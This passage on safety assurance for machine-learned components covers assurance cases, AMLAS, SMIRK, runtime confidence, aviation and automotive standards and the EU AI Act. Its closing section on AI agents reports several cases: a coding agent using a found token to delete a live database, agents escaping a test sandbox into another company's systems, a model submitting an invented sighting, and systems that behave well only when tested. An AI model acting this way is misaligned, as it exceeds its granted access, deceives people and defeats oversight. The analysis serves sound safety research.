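Gacek and colleagues used Resolute on a drone whose motors should act only on messages that have passed through a decryption program. In one version of the AADL model, a safety controller could bypass this program. The assurance case failed at the connection that allowed the bypass, although its claims and rules were identical to those in a successful case. When the team moved from a simplified model to one of the real drone, with seven times as many software components, they had to change very few rules.

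A learned component needs extra rules. Replacing network N12 with N13 changes no connections, so the claim about the monitor correctly stays marked true, but a claim about accuracy could also stay marked true when its evidence no longer applies. An engineer could prevent this by recording the installed and tested versions in the AADL model and requiring them to match.

Gacek and colleagues also note that Resolute cannot check whether the rules are sensible. It guarantees only that the assurance case follows from them, and experts still have to review the argument.

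### Storing and sharing the argument

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an OMG standard, defines how software should store an assurance case, whichever notation people use to draw it. As a metamodel, it specifies which kinds of element a case may contain and how they may be related. It covers the argument, the evidence and the vocabulary, and lets an author mark a claim as assumed, in need of support or defeated. Tools that follow the standard can exchange cases, and a program can list every claim that still needs support. The standard covers only the form of the argument, so its quality still depends on the author.

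NASA's tool AdvoCATE stores the argument together with the engineering items behind it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes these items, which include logs of hazards, requirements and evidence, and a *safety architecture* that models how the system prevents each hazard or limits its effects. AdvoCATE draws the architecture as bow-tie diagrams, with causes on the left, a hazard in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers on the paths between them.

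One example is an aircraft taxiing by camera at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. The hazard is straying too far from the centre line, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. The causes are a controller malfunction and centre-line markings that the camera cannot see. Four barriers help to prevent the hazard, including a run-time monitor and a switch away from the faulty perception system. If the aircraft strays anyway, emergency braking is a fifth barrier. Together, the five barriers reduce the risk from medium to low.

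This structure lets engineers calculate risk as well as argue about it. In a hypothetical example, if the markings disappear on one trip in 1,000, the switch fails one time in 100 and the brakes fail one time in 10, the aircraft leaves the runway on one trip in a million. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. A wet surface that hides the paint and lengthens the braking distance would make the true risk higher than calculated.

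### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component while a team develops the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a pattern, a reusable GSN argument with blanks for the project's own claims and evidence.

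| Stage | What the team does | What it has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identifies the system safety requirements that apply to the learned component | The component meets them in its operating environment |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable limits on performance and robustness | The limits preserve the intent of the original requirements |
| 3. Data | Writes data requirements and produces three datasets | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
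| 4. Learning | Trains several candidate networks and selects one | The type of network, its settings and the training process are appropriate |
| 5. Verification | Tests the network on unseen data, attempts proofs, or does both | The network meets every limit |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the network and tests the whole system | The requirements still hold after installation and during operation |

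In the second stage, a requirement to identify pedestrians "in their correct position" might become a 5-pixel limit on the error in each image. The team has to justify this translation, usually through expert review or by simulating a system that only just meets the limits.

In the third stage, developers train networks on the first dataset and use the second to compare candidate networks. A separate group collects the third to find realistic ways of making the network fail, and keeps it from the developers so that they cannot tune the network to particular images. The team also has to report gaps in the data. In one example, a network recognises 43 road signs under seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. If the data include no partly hidden 40-mph sign in light rain in the early morning, somebody has to explain why the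 gap is acceptable.

An assurance case also needs evidence that the data labels are accurate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same network made 30% fewer errors when specialists agreed on each label through discussion rather than by majority vote.

In the sixth stage, the team lists the wrong outputs it expects and plans how the system will respond. It also has to monitor important assumptions during operation. For instance, if a pedestrian detector works only in daylight, the car could measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk. When a test fails at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier stage and collect more data or revise the requirements.

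AMLAS explicitly assumes that the system safety requirements given to the component are correct. If 8 metres is the wrong limit for the taxiing aircraft, a flawless AMLAS case for its network will not reveal the mistake. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require the safety case for the whole system to justify those requirements separately.

### The shape of SMIRK's safety case

The SMIRK emergency braking project followed AMLAS from beginning to end, and Borg and colleagues believe it was the first complete application by people other than the method's authors. Its case contains 34 items of evidence. In outline, the argument is:

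- The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the operational design domain.
  - The trained network meets them.
    - It recognises pedestrians well enough (test results).
    - The component rejects objects unlike those in its training data (the anomaly detector).
    - These two requirements preserve the intent of the system's requirements (a formal inspection).
    - The data and the training process were adequate (validation reports and development logs).
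  - The component also meets them in the complete system.
    - It passes the planned driving scenarios (simulator tests).
    - The system detects erroneous inputs and outputs and responds acceptably (the anomaly detector).

The team also justified choosing tests over proofs by arguing that formal methods were less mature for a network as complex as SMIRK's.

This form of the case shows how much depends on the anomaly detector, which supports both the claim that SMIRK detects errors and the claim that it responds to them acceptably. When the detector rejects an object, SMIRK leaves braking to the driver. This is reasonable if the object is a traffic cone, but if the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the car will not brake by itself, with less than 4 seconds to a collision. In the tests, the detector rejected one kind of pedestrian, the construction worker, thousands of times.

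The detector also could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in the log of expected errors that AMLAS requires. A reviewer can trace the claim about acceptable responses to that log and ask what prevents needless braking within 10 metres.

### Updating a case from operating data

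Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, review 112 studies and argue that traditional safety cases depend on conditions that AI systems often lack: a full specification, hazards that analysts can identify in advance, and a design that stays fixed after approval. Developers may discover what a network can do only after training it, and a supplier may replace the network without notice.

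Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence and offer reusable templates for combining them. One kind of argument is comparative, for example that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. They point out that the older system may never have had a formal safety assessment, so matching it would be weak evidence of safety. They apply their templates to a government system for evaluating tenders. This demonstration is useful, but one application cannot show whether cases built from the templates are more reliable than others.

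Their proposals include updating the case with results from operation. A case that engineers or software revise in this way is called a *dynamic assurance case*. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes work that connects monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation.

Denney and Pai want to detect *practical drift*, in which people gradually relax safety measures because nothing has gone wrong. For example, an operator might let aircraft stray further from the line, or delay the switch to backup perception, to get more of them through an airport. Trips become faster and no accident follows, so the change appears safe even if the risk has risen. They compare this to keeping up with traffic that is moving faster than the speed limit.

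Their remedy is to attach *safety indicators* to claims and barriers. Each indicator sets a threshold for a measured quantity over a given amount of operation, such as at most one runway departure in a million taxi operations. At 1,000 operations a day, collecting that much data would take almost three years. Indicators for individual barriers can give an earlier warning. If the switch to backup perception fails more often than planned, engineers can recalculate the risk before any aircraft leaves the runway.

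A fleet can meet the limit on every indicator for particular conditions and still exceed its overall limit. Denney and Pai suggest that if a tenth of all operations take place in certain conditions, the limit for those conditions could be one departure in 100,000 operations. That allots the whole permitted risk, one departure in a million operations, to a tenth of the traffic. If ten sets of conditions, each covering a tenth of operations, had this limit, an aircraft fleet could have ten departures in a million operations without breaking any of them.

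#### The assurance measure for taxiing

Asaadi and colleagues update confidence during a single taxiing trip. Their *assurance measure* is

$$\Pr(|d| < 2),$$

the probability that the aircraft's true distance *d* from the centre line is less than 2 metres. They calculate it with a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that combines the current image, the recent estimates and the way the aircraft moves. This divides the true distance into nine intervals, updates the probability of each, and forecasts them for the next 2 seconds.

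If the probability of being at least 2 metres out reaches 30%, the claim that the aircraft is taxiing reliably no longer holds. The team used the measure and a simple model of the risk of leaving the runway to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping. The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement about how to avoid leaving the runway without stopping too often.

The assurance measure performed much better than the position estimate alone in some conditions. Under overcast skies at 12:15, one trained network's estimates identified 1% of cases in which the aircraft was too far out, while the measure identified 99%, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of cases in which the aircraft was close enough. On a clear day at 11:45, the measure increased detection from 20% to 80%, with 2% false alarms.

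The probability model's behaviour on unfamiliar data is more worrying, because Asaadi and colleagues report that it then spreads its probabilities evenly. If each of the nine intervals gets the same share, the two beyond 2 metres together get 2/9, or about 22%. This is below the 30% threshold, so the aircraft could keep going when its position is least certain. A separate detector for unfamiliar images might prevent this.

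#### Changing the confidence in a claim

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach three numbers to a claim: belief that it is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty. After *r* successes and *s* failures, these are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1, and the uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the example, a network found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in tests, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The team then adds some uncertainty to allow for possible flaws in the dataset.

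During operation, a monitor counts the camera frames in which the network misses too large a share of the nearby cones. Adding 100 operational frames, 20 of them bad, to the earlier test results would lower the expected success rate only from 95.6% to 95.0%, because those results would outweigh the new frames. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore raise confidence gradually after good frames, but move belief to disbelief immediately after a violation.

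This produces a faster warning, but the resulting number is no longer an ordinary estimate of the success rate. The monitor also needs the true positions of the cones. The simulator supplies them, but a car on a real road would need another reliable way to find cones that its network had missed.

### From a complete trace to a safe aircraft

A complete set of trace links can show that every hazard has a constraint, every constraint has a requirement and every requirement has evidence. To conclude that the aircraft is safe, engineers need five premises:

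1. The hazard list includes every state in which the aircraft could contribute to a loss.
2. If the safety constraints hold, none of those hazards arises.
3. If every component meets its requirements, the safety constraints hold.
4. Every component meets its requirements in the stated operating conditions.
5. The aircraft operates only in those conditions.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows. Under the fifth premise, the aircraft operates in conditions where its components meet their requirements, so the constraints hold and no listed hazard arises, and the list includes every hazard. The trace links help people find the evidence for each premise, but they are not evidence that any premise is true.

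| Premise | Supporting evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazards complete | Hazard analysis and accident records | Whether anything is missing, such as a truck parked on the line |
| 2. Constraints sufficient | Calculations and simulations of the aircraft's motion | Whether the margins allow for gusts and slippery pavement |
| 3. Requirements faithful | Contracts, proofs about the whole system and expert review | Whether 8 metres is the right limit for the nose wheel |
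| 4. Components compliant | Tests, network verifiers and suppliers' specifications | Whether the test images resemble those in service |
| 5. Conditions respected | Run-time monitors and operating procedures | Whether the listed conditions include everything that matters |

The second premise holds almost automatically when a constraint negates a hazard, as in "the aircraft must not leave its taxiway". It needs more support when engineers replace that constraint with one that is easier to act on, such as starting to steer back within 1 second.

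Most of the methods for learned components concern the fourth premise, and AMLAS explicitly leaves the first two, and part of the third, to the wider safety case. This can encourage a team to keep improving the part of the argument that is easiest to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers are 95% confident in each of the five premises. If they don't know how the doubts are related, they can conclude only that the probability of all five holding is at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%. Further testing that raises confidence in the fourth premise to 99.9% raises this lower bound only to about 80%. The engineers' time could be better spent looking for missing hazards.

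For a learned component, the fourth premise also usually concerns a failure rate, since no network is always right. The conclusion is then that losses are sufficiently unlikely, and someone has to decide how unlikely they must be.

### Bias, confidence and empty arguments

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. A well-known example is the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They had misjudged the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

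One way to counter this bias is to include the objections in the case. A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which give reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give reasons to doubt it. For the claim that the aircraft stays on its taxiway, a simulated run that ended on the grass would be a rebutting defeater. The lack of crossing runways in result V8 would be an undercutting defeater, because the aircraft might still handle them. The team could answer it by testing crossings or by excluding them from the operational design domain.

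Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. But an author who has never thought about crossing runways will not write a defeater about them. Independent reviewers might think of them, so the team held two workshops in which outside experts looked for defeaters. AMLAS similarly requires verification to be independent of development, to a degree that depends on how critical the component is.

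Liability can make review harder. SMIRK's industrial partners were so reluctant to have their names associated with it that the project removed most of the record of who contributed what. A reviewer who doubts a judgement may therefore be unable to find the person who made it.

Measuring confidence in the whole argument is also difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic". They expect many teams to deal with defeaters until the remaining doubts seem insignificant, then describe their confidence as "adequate". Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed numerical methods in 2017 and found that the methods could give implausible results and that their proponents had rarely tested them in experiments.

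Numbers are more useful when engineers can compare them with measurements. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, a statistical model predicts a range for the taxiing network's error on each image. About 95% of the true errors should have fallen within the range, but 91% did, so the model was slightly overconfident. Engineers have no comparable way to check the probability that a hazard list is complete.

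Another risk is that an automatically generated case can look thorough even if its rules are worthless. Resolute can produce a large case from a few rules, and ScenicProver generates cases from contracts. If a Resolute rule declared every component safe without conditions, the resulting case would have no failed claims. Templates can also make a weak case look thorough if a team treats them as forms to fill in.

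SMIRK's assurance case has substantial content and a complete structure, but the team still passed a system that exceeds a written limit on missed pedestrians. Outsiders can see this discrepancy because the team published the claim, the limit and the test result, rather than only stating that SMIRK had passed its tests.

There is little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases help reviewers find faults. The studies of Resolute and SMIRK show that engineers can build such cases, but do not compare reviewers who had a case with reviewers who did not. The experiment by Briand and colleagues on safety inspections comes closest, but it gave inspectors design extracts rather than an argument. Researchers could test the question directly by planting faults in a project's evidence, such as leaving crossing runways out of the simulations, and giving the same evidence to two groups of reviewers.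 Only one group would also receive the argument, so any difference in the faults they found would be due to the argument.

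## What standards and law require to be traced

An aircraft maker has to persuade a certification authority as well as its own reviewers, and the authority decides which trace links it needs to see. Avionics developers have had to keep such links for decades. The rules for learned components are newer, and some of the most important were still drafts in late 2026.

### DO-178C and the link that breaks

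American and European authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA, as the way to show that airborne software is acceptable. Its demands depend on the software's level, which runs from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where a fault has no effect on safety. At the stricter levels, the developer of the taxiing controller would link four kinds of item:

1. A system requirement assigned to software, such as keeping the aircraft within 8 metres of the line.
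2. A high-level software requirement, such as steering towards the line when the estimate exceeds 2 metres.
3. A low-level requirement that a programmer can code directly, such as "if the estimate is above 2, command 5 degrees left".
4. The source code.

The links run in both directions, so reviewers can trace requirements down to code to check whether the developer has implemented them all, and trace code back up to find any that doesn't correspond to a requirement. Each requirement also links to its test cases, and through them to the test results.

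*Structural coverage* is a second check for unrequested code. It measures how much of the program runs during the tests that the developer wrote from the requirements. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

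The program that runs a trained network passes these checks easily. It multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, replaces negative results with zero and repeats. A developer can trace each of those lines to a low-level requirement. Traceability fails one level higher, between the low-level design, which now includes two million weights, and the high-level requirement that the estimate be within 1 metre of the truth. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing a new standard, describes the same gap: the machine produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace it directly to the function's purpose.

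A developer could correctly link the whole file of weights to the requirement. But the link could not reveal an unwanted behaviour, such as a response to shadows, because no separate part of the file corresponds to that behaviour.

Coverage also fails to measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. One photograph of a taxiway runs every line of the network's program and, because it produces both negative and positive intermediate results, covers both outcomes of the program's only decision. The controller's 2-metre rule, by contrast, needs a test on each side of the limit.

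### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill this gap with *learning assurance*. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the component meets its requirements and copes with inputs it was not trained on. EASA draws the process as a W, in which the outer strokes are the usual V for developing the system and the inner strokes cover data, training and the checks on both. Parts without machine learning follow the usual V.

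The second issue of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) sets objectives that substitute for the missing link. Developers trace each parameter of the component's operational design domain to the matching parameter of the aircraft's operational domain, if one exists. Image blur from a vibrating camera, for example, has no match. Developers also trace every dataset to its source through all intermediate versions, and show that each operation on the data can be reproduced. They record the training curves and any later compression of the network. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the training or validation sets.

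"Derived" has different meanings in SysML and avionics. In SysML, a derive link connects a requirement to its source. In avionics, a *derived requirement* may have no higher-level source, because it arose during development. For example, the team might find that TaxiNet trains better on images with the edges cropped off, and make cropping a requirement. No aircraft-level requirement mentions cropping, so the new requirement has no source to link to. Yet the crop could remove the centre line from view when the aircraft is 7 metres away from it. EASA therefore wants developers to pass all such requirements to the people who do the safety assessment.

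The hardest objective asks for quantified bounds on *generalisation*, the difference between the error rate seen in development and the rate in operation. EASA gives a classical bound on this gap *G*:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns this type of network could fit. Suppose *d* is two million, the number of weights in a typical taxiing network. With 200 million training images, the bound on the gap is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 250 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and allows bounds from a large separate test set instead, which do not depend on the network's size. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard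 bound puts the gap at under 2 points with 99.9% confidence. The evidence then comes from testing alone, and it is difficult to ensure that test samples are representative and independent.

None of this is binding yet. EASA (2026) dates its first formal proposal for rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) says extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. Until rules exist, EASA handles applications one at a time, with special conditions based on the concept paper.

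### A joint standard, still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to develop a standard named both ARP6983 and ED-324. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Documents with worked use cases and supporting information should follow in mid-2027.

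The draft's basic unit for assurance is the *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more trained networks and the data processing they need. System requirements trace to the constituent, and its own requirements trace to data, training and verification. DO-178C then applies to the program that runs the network on the aircraft. The developer also has to show that the network in that program still performs as it did after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that tests of the separate software and hardware items cannot establish this, so the developer has to check it after integration. For example, if TaxiNet's weights lose precision on a smaller processor, its estimates can get worse even if the code has no errors.

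The first issue of the standard covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. If the safety assessment put automated taxiing at level A or B, the system's makers could not use the standard. EASA's initial policy also goes only up to level C.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be acceptable. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA has criticised the joint draft for focusing on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants applicants to write requirements on properties of the network itself, including its expected error,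 its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. A good process record for the retrained TaxiNet would count for much under the joint draft, whereas the FAA's assessment would depend on what the new network does.

### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. It requires trace links similar to those in DO-178C. Each safety requirement must refer to its source at the level above, the requirements or design elements below that realise it, and its verification. The top level consists of safety goals, which come from a hazard analysis and are graded from A to D by the rigour they require.

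ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction in this sense, such as when a network misreads a shadow even though every part is working as built. Engineers must link a weakness in the function to the *triggering conditions* that expose it, and link those conditions to the hazardous behaviour that could follow. For TaxiNet, the weakness would be that the network confuses shadow edges with paint, the triggering condition would be a clear afternoon, and the hazardous behaviour would be a turn away from the line. The engineers must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions that nobody has identified.

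ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI components. Its chain of requirements runs from the vehicle's safety requirements to those on the AI system, then to those on datasets, training and testing. It also calls for an assurance argument that the AI system meets its requirements. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement than a full ISO standard and can be issued faster.

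UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It leaves the choice of engineering methods largely open but requires claims, arguments and evidence on a long list of topics. An independent assessor reviews these. The manufacturer also has to attach measurements from operation to the claims, so that it notices if a claim turns out false on the road. The joint aviation committee drew on UL 4600 and AMLAS for its draft.

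### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Article 11 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, obliges the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including:

- the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
- the architecture, showing how the software components build on or feed into each other
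- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the test data, the measures of accuracy, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- changes made to the system during its life.

Annex IV requires reasons, which a trace link alone does not record, but it does not require providers to link each requirement to its tests. A provider could therefore file every listed item and still leave a reader unable to tell which requirement a given test report supports.

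The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original text applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of Article 113 gives the dates that apply, which may differ from those in the 2024 version.

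The Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 11, and other articles do the same for motor vehicles. EASA proposes to bring those requirements into aviation through NPA 2025-07. The makers of a taxiing system would keep records to comply with EASA's rules, once adopted, rather than with Article 11 itself.

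| Rule | Item to be traced | Form of evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | System requirements, software requirements, code and tests, in both directions | Trace data, test results, structural coverage | In use since 2011 |
| EASA learning assurance | Operating conditions, data sources, datasets, training and the trained network | Data checks, training records, tests on separate data | Guidance since 2021; first rules proposed in November 2025 |
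| ARP6983/ED-324 | System requirements to the machine learning constituent, its data and its implementation | Learning assurance records, tests after integration | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Safety goals to requirements, design and verification | Verification reports, safety case | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses and triggering conditions to hazardous behaviour | Scenario tests, argument about remaining risk | Published in 2022 |
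| ISO/PAS 8800 | Vehicle safety requirements to AI requirements and datasets | Assurance argument for the AI system | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety claims to arguments and evidence | Safety case, independent assessment, operating data | Third edition, 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Design choices, data, tests and changes | Technical documentation | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties phased in, with later dates proposed in 2025 |

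### Does machine learning break the V?

The W-shaped process assumes that the V-model can be extended. But Philip Koopman, an embedded-systems safety specialist who led the writing of UL 4600, argued at a seminar in April 2026 that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic and not rigorous, as reported in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026). In Shaw's description, the V-model relies on rigorous checks wherever one level hands over to the next, and often on suppliers who each work from a precise specification. If a component supports only probabilistic claims, the checks above it can no longer be exact.

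Probability alone does not seem to make the V-model unworkable. Engineers have long used it with hardware failure rates, and a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly say that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable".

The loss of a precise specification is more damaging. A supplier who receives a drawing of a steering motor can build it, and the aircraft maker can check the motor against the drawing. But a supplier asked for 99% of estimates within 1 metre can deliver the network from the earlier example, which meets that specification and still takes the aircraft off the taxiway because it makes consecutive errors on a crossing runway. Better testing at the bottom of the V would not help, because the fault is in the specification, which could not be made precise enough at the level above.

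The National Academies accept much of this diagnosis and still keep the V, changing it phase by phase.

In the requirements phase, engineers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios and specify how much training data the component needs for each one and how that data must vary. They estimate the amount from a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of examples. To use invented figures, suppose TaxiNet's error rate at crossings is 4% with 10,000 images and 2% with 40,000. If quadrupling the data keeps halving the error, a target of 0.5% needs 640,000 images. The team may then decide that a second sensor is cheaper than collecting that many images. If several teams write the requirements independently, comparing the results gives some evidence that the requirements are right.

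In the implementation phase, the team collects the data, trains the network and calibrates its confidence, so that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. In the last phase, a separate team with its own data measures the error rate in each scenario instead of a single average. It also checks whether the network relies on shortcuts, as one network did when it told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Changing the backgrounds of the test images can expose such shortcuts.

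Scenario testing would have caught the crossing runway if the catalogue had included one. It also requires many tests. Showing a 99.9% success rate with 99.9% confidence for one scenario takes about 6,900 independent tests without a failure, so a catalogue of 100 scenarios takes about 690,000.

The report identifies gaps in the adapted V. Engineers lack tools for specifying data, methods for finding shortcuts need to improve, and nobody can fully check a novelty detector before deployment. The report also finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their training trades accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. It calls for redesigned components that maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain.

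So the two sides are closer than they first appear. The V still works for organising the work and deciding who checks what. But it no longer provides a specification at each level that the level below can be shown to meet in full, which is what made it convincing for ordinary software. The regulators' limits are consistent with this. They are prepared to consider statistical evidence where a failure would be minor or major, but have not yet agreed on how to accept it where a failure could be catastrophic.

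### Is a system model compulsory?

None of the rules in the table requires a model. DO-178C requires trace data, which can be kept in a spreadsheet. Its supplement DO-331 adds objectives for developers who use models, but leaves them to decide whether to use any. EASA asks for a description of the component's architecture, and Annex IV requires a description of the system's. Both can be ordinary documents. ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring a model, because for its two strictest grades it highly recommends writing safety requirements and software architecture in semi-formal notations, a category that includes SysML diagrams. A manufacturer may use something else if it can justify the choice.

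The rules do require records that stay correct as the design changes, which gives a system model a practical advantage over documents. EASA's guidance alone calls for a developer to connect operating conditions, data requirements, three datasets, training records and test results, and to reassess the affected objectives whenever the platform that runs the network changes. A careful team can manage that in documents for one version of one network. After the tenth retraining, the team would have to find every outdated entry by hand, whereas a query on the model's typed links could list them.

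## Agents and general-purpose AI models

The rules in the previous section cover components with a single function, such as estimating an aircraft's position. Large language models can be used for many different tasks, and many developers now let them act as well as answer questions. Such an *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that, for example, search a database or send an email. The model writes a *tool call*, which is text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

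*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, gives the example of a charity whose agent reads donor records, queries a database, answers questions from staff, and drafts and sends emails. The charity instructs the agent not to disclose confidential donor information. That instruction is only text that influences the language model's output, so it cannot rule out a disclosure the way a locked database could. The charity needs some other reason to believe the agent is safe, and researchers disagree about whether safety engineering can provide one.

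### The case against

Model-based assurance needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings, a finite description of the operating conditions, a specification whose violations people can recognise, and behaviour that stays the same whether or not the system is being tested. Critics doubt that a general-purpose agent meets any of these requirements. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it reasons about a world that contains it.

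The system boundary is already hard to draw. Long explains that if designers draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they must answer for things they cannot control. An agent can also cross the boundary they drew. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. A system model of the test environment would probably have shown no connection between the agent and that database.

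In another incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Runs that were supposed to be independent had shared their discoveries. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether "the agent" was the weights, one running copy, the copy with its tools, or the whole group, because engineers would need to fix something different in each case. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, puts more weight on the conditions OpenAI created, including letting the agents choose their own methods. On that view, the boundary was partly OpenAI's design decision.

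An agent's operating conditions are harder to list than an aircraft's because the agent's input can be any text. In *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed defining an operational design domain for general AI systems, as car makers do for cars. But a charity whose agent reads email cannot list everything a stranger might write, including text designed to manipulate the agent. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) argues that the generality of language models leaves them under-specified, which makes it harder to set safety constraints and produce evidence before deployment.

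Safe behaviour is also hard to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A list of forbidden actions is easier to check but may have gaps. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, reports that Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a police form about an unsolved killing, the model submitted an invented sighting, which a spam filter stopped before investigators saw it. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting a form.

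The last difficulty, which Dalrymple and colleagues point out, is that a system might recognise features found only in tests and behave well only when it detects them. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* adds that someone may be 80% confident that an AI system has no hidden aims and still have no way to check. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, concludes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a language model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

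These points count strongly against the claim that a language model is safe in general, but less against a claim such as "no email leaves this charity without approval". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls safety in a stated context of use "downstream", and concerns such as whether a language model can evade human control "upstream". Most of engineers' methods are for downstream safety.

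### Specifying the actions at the interface

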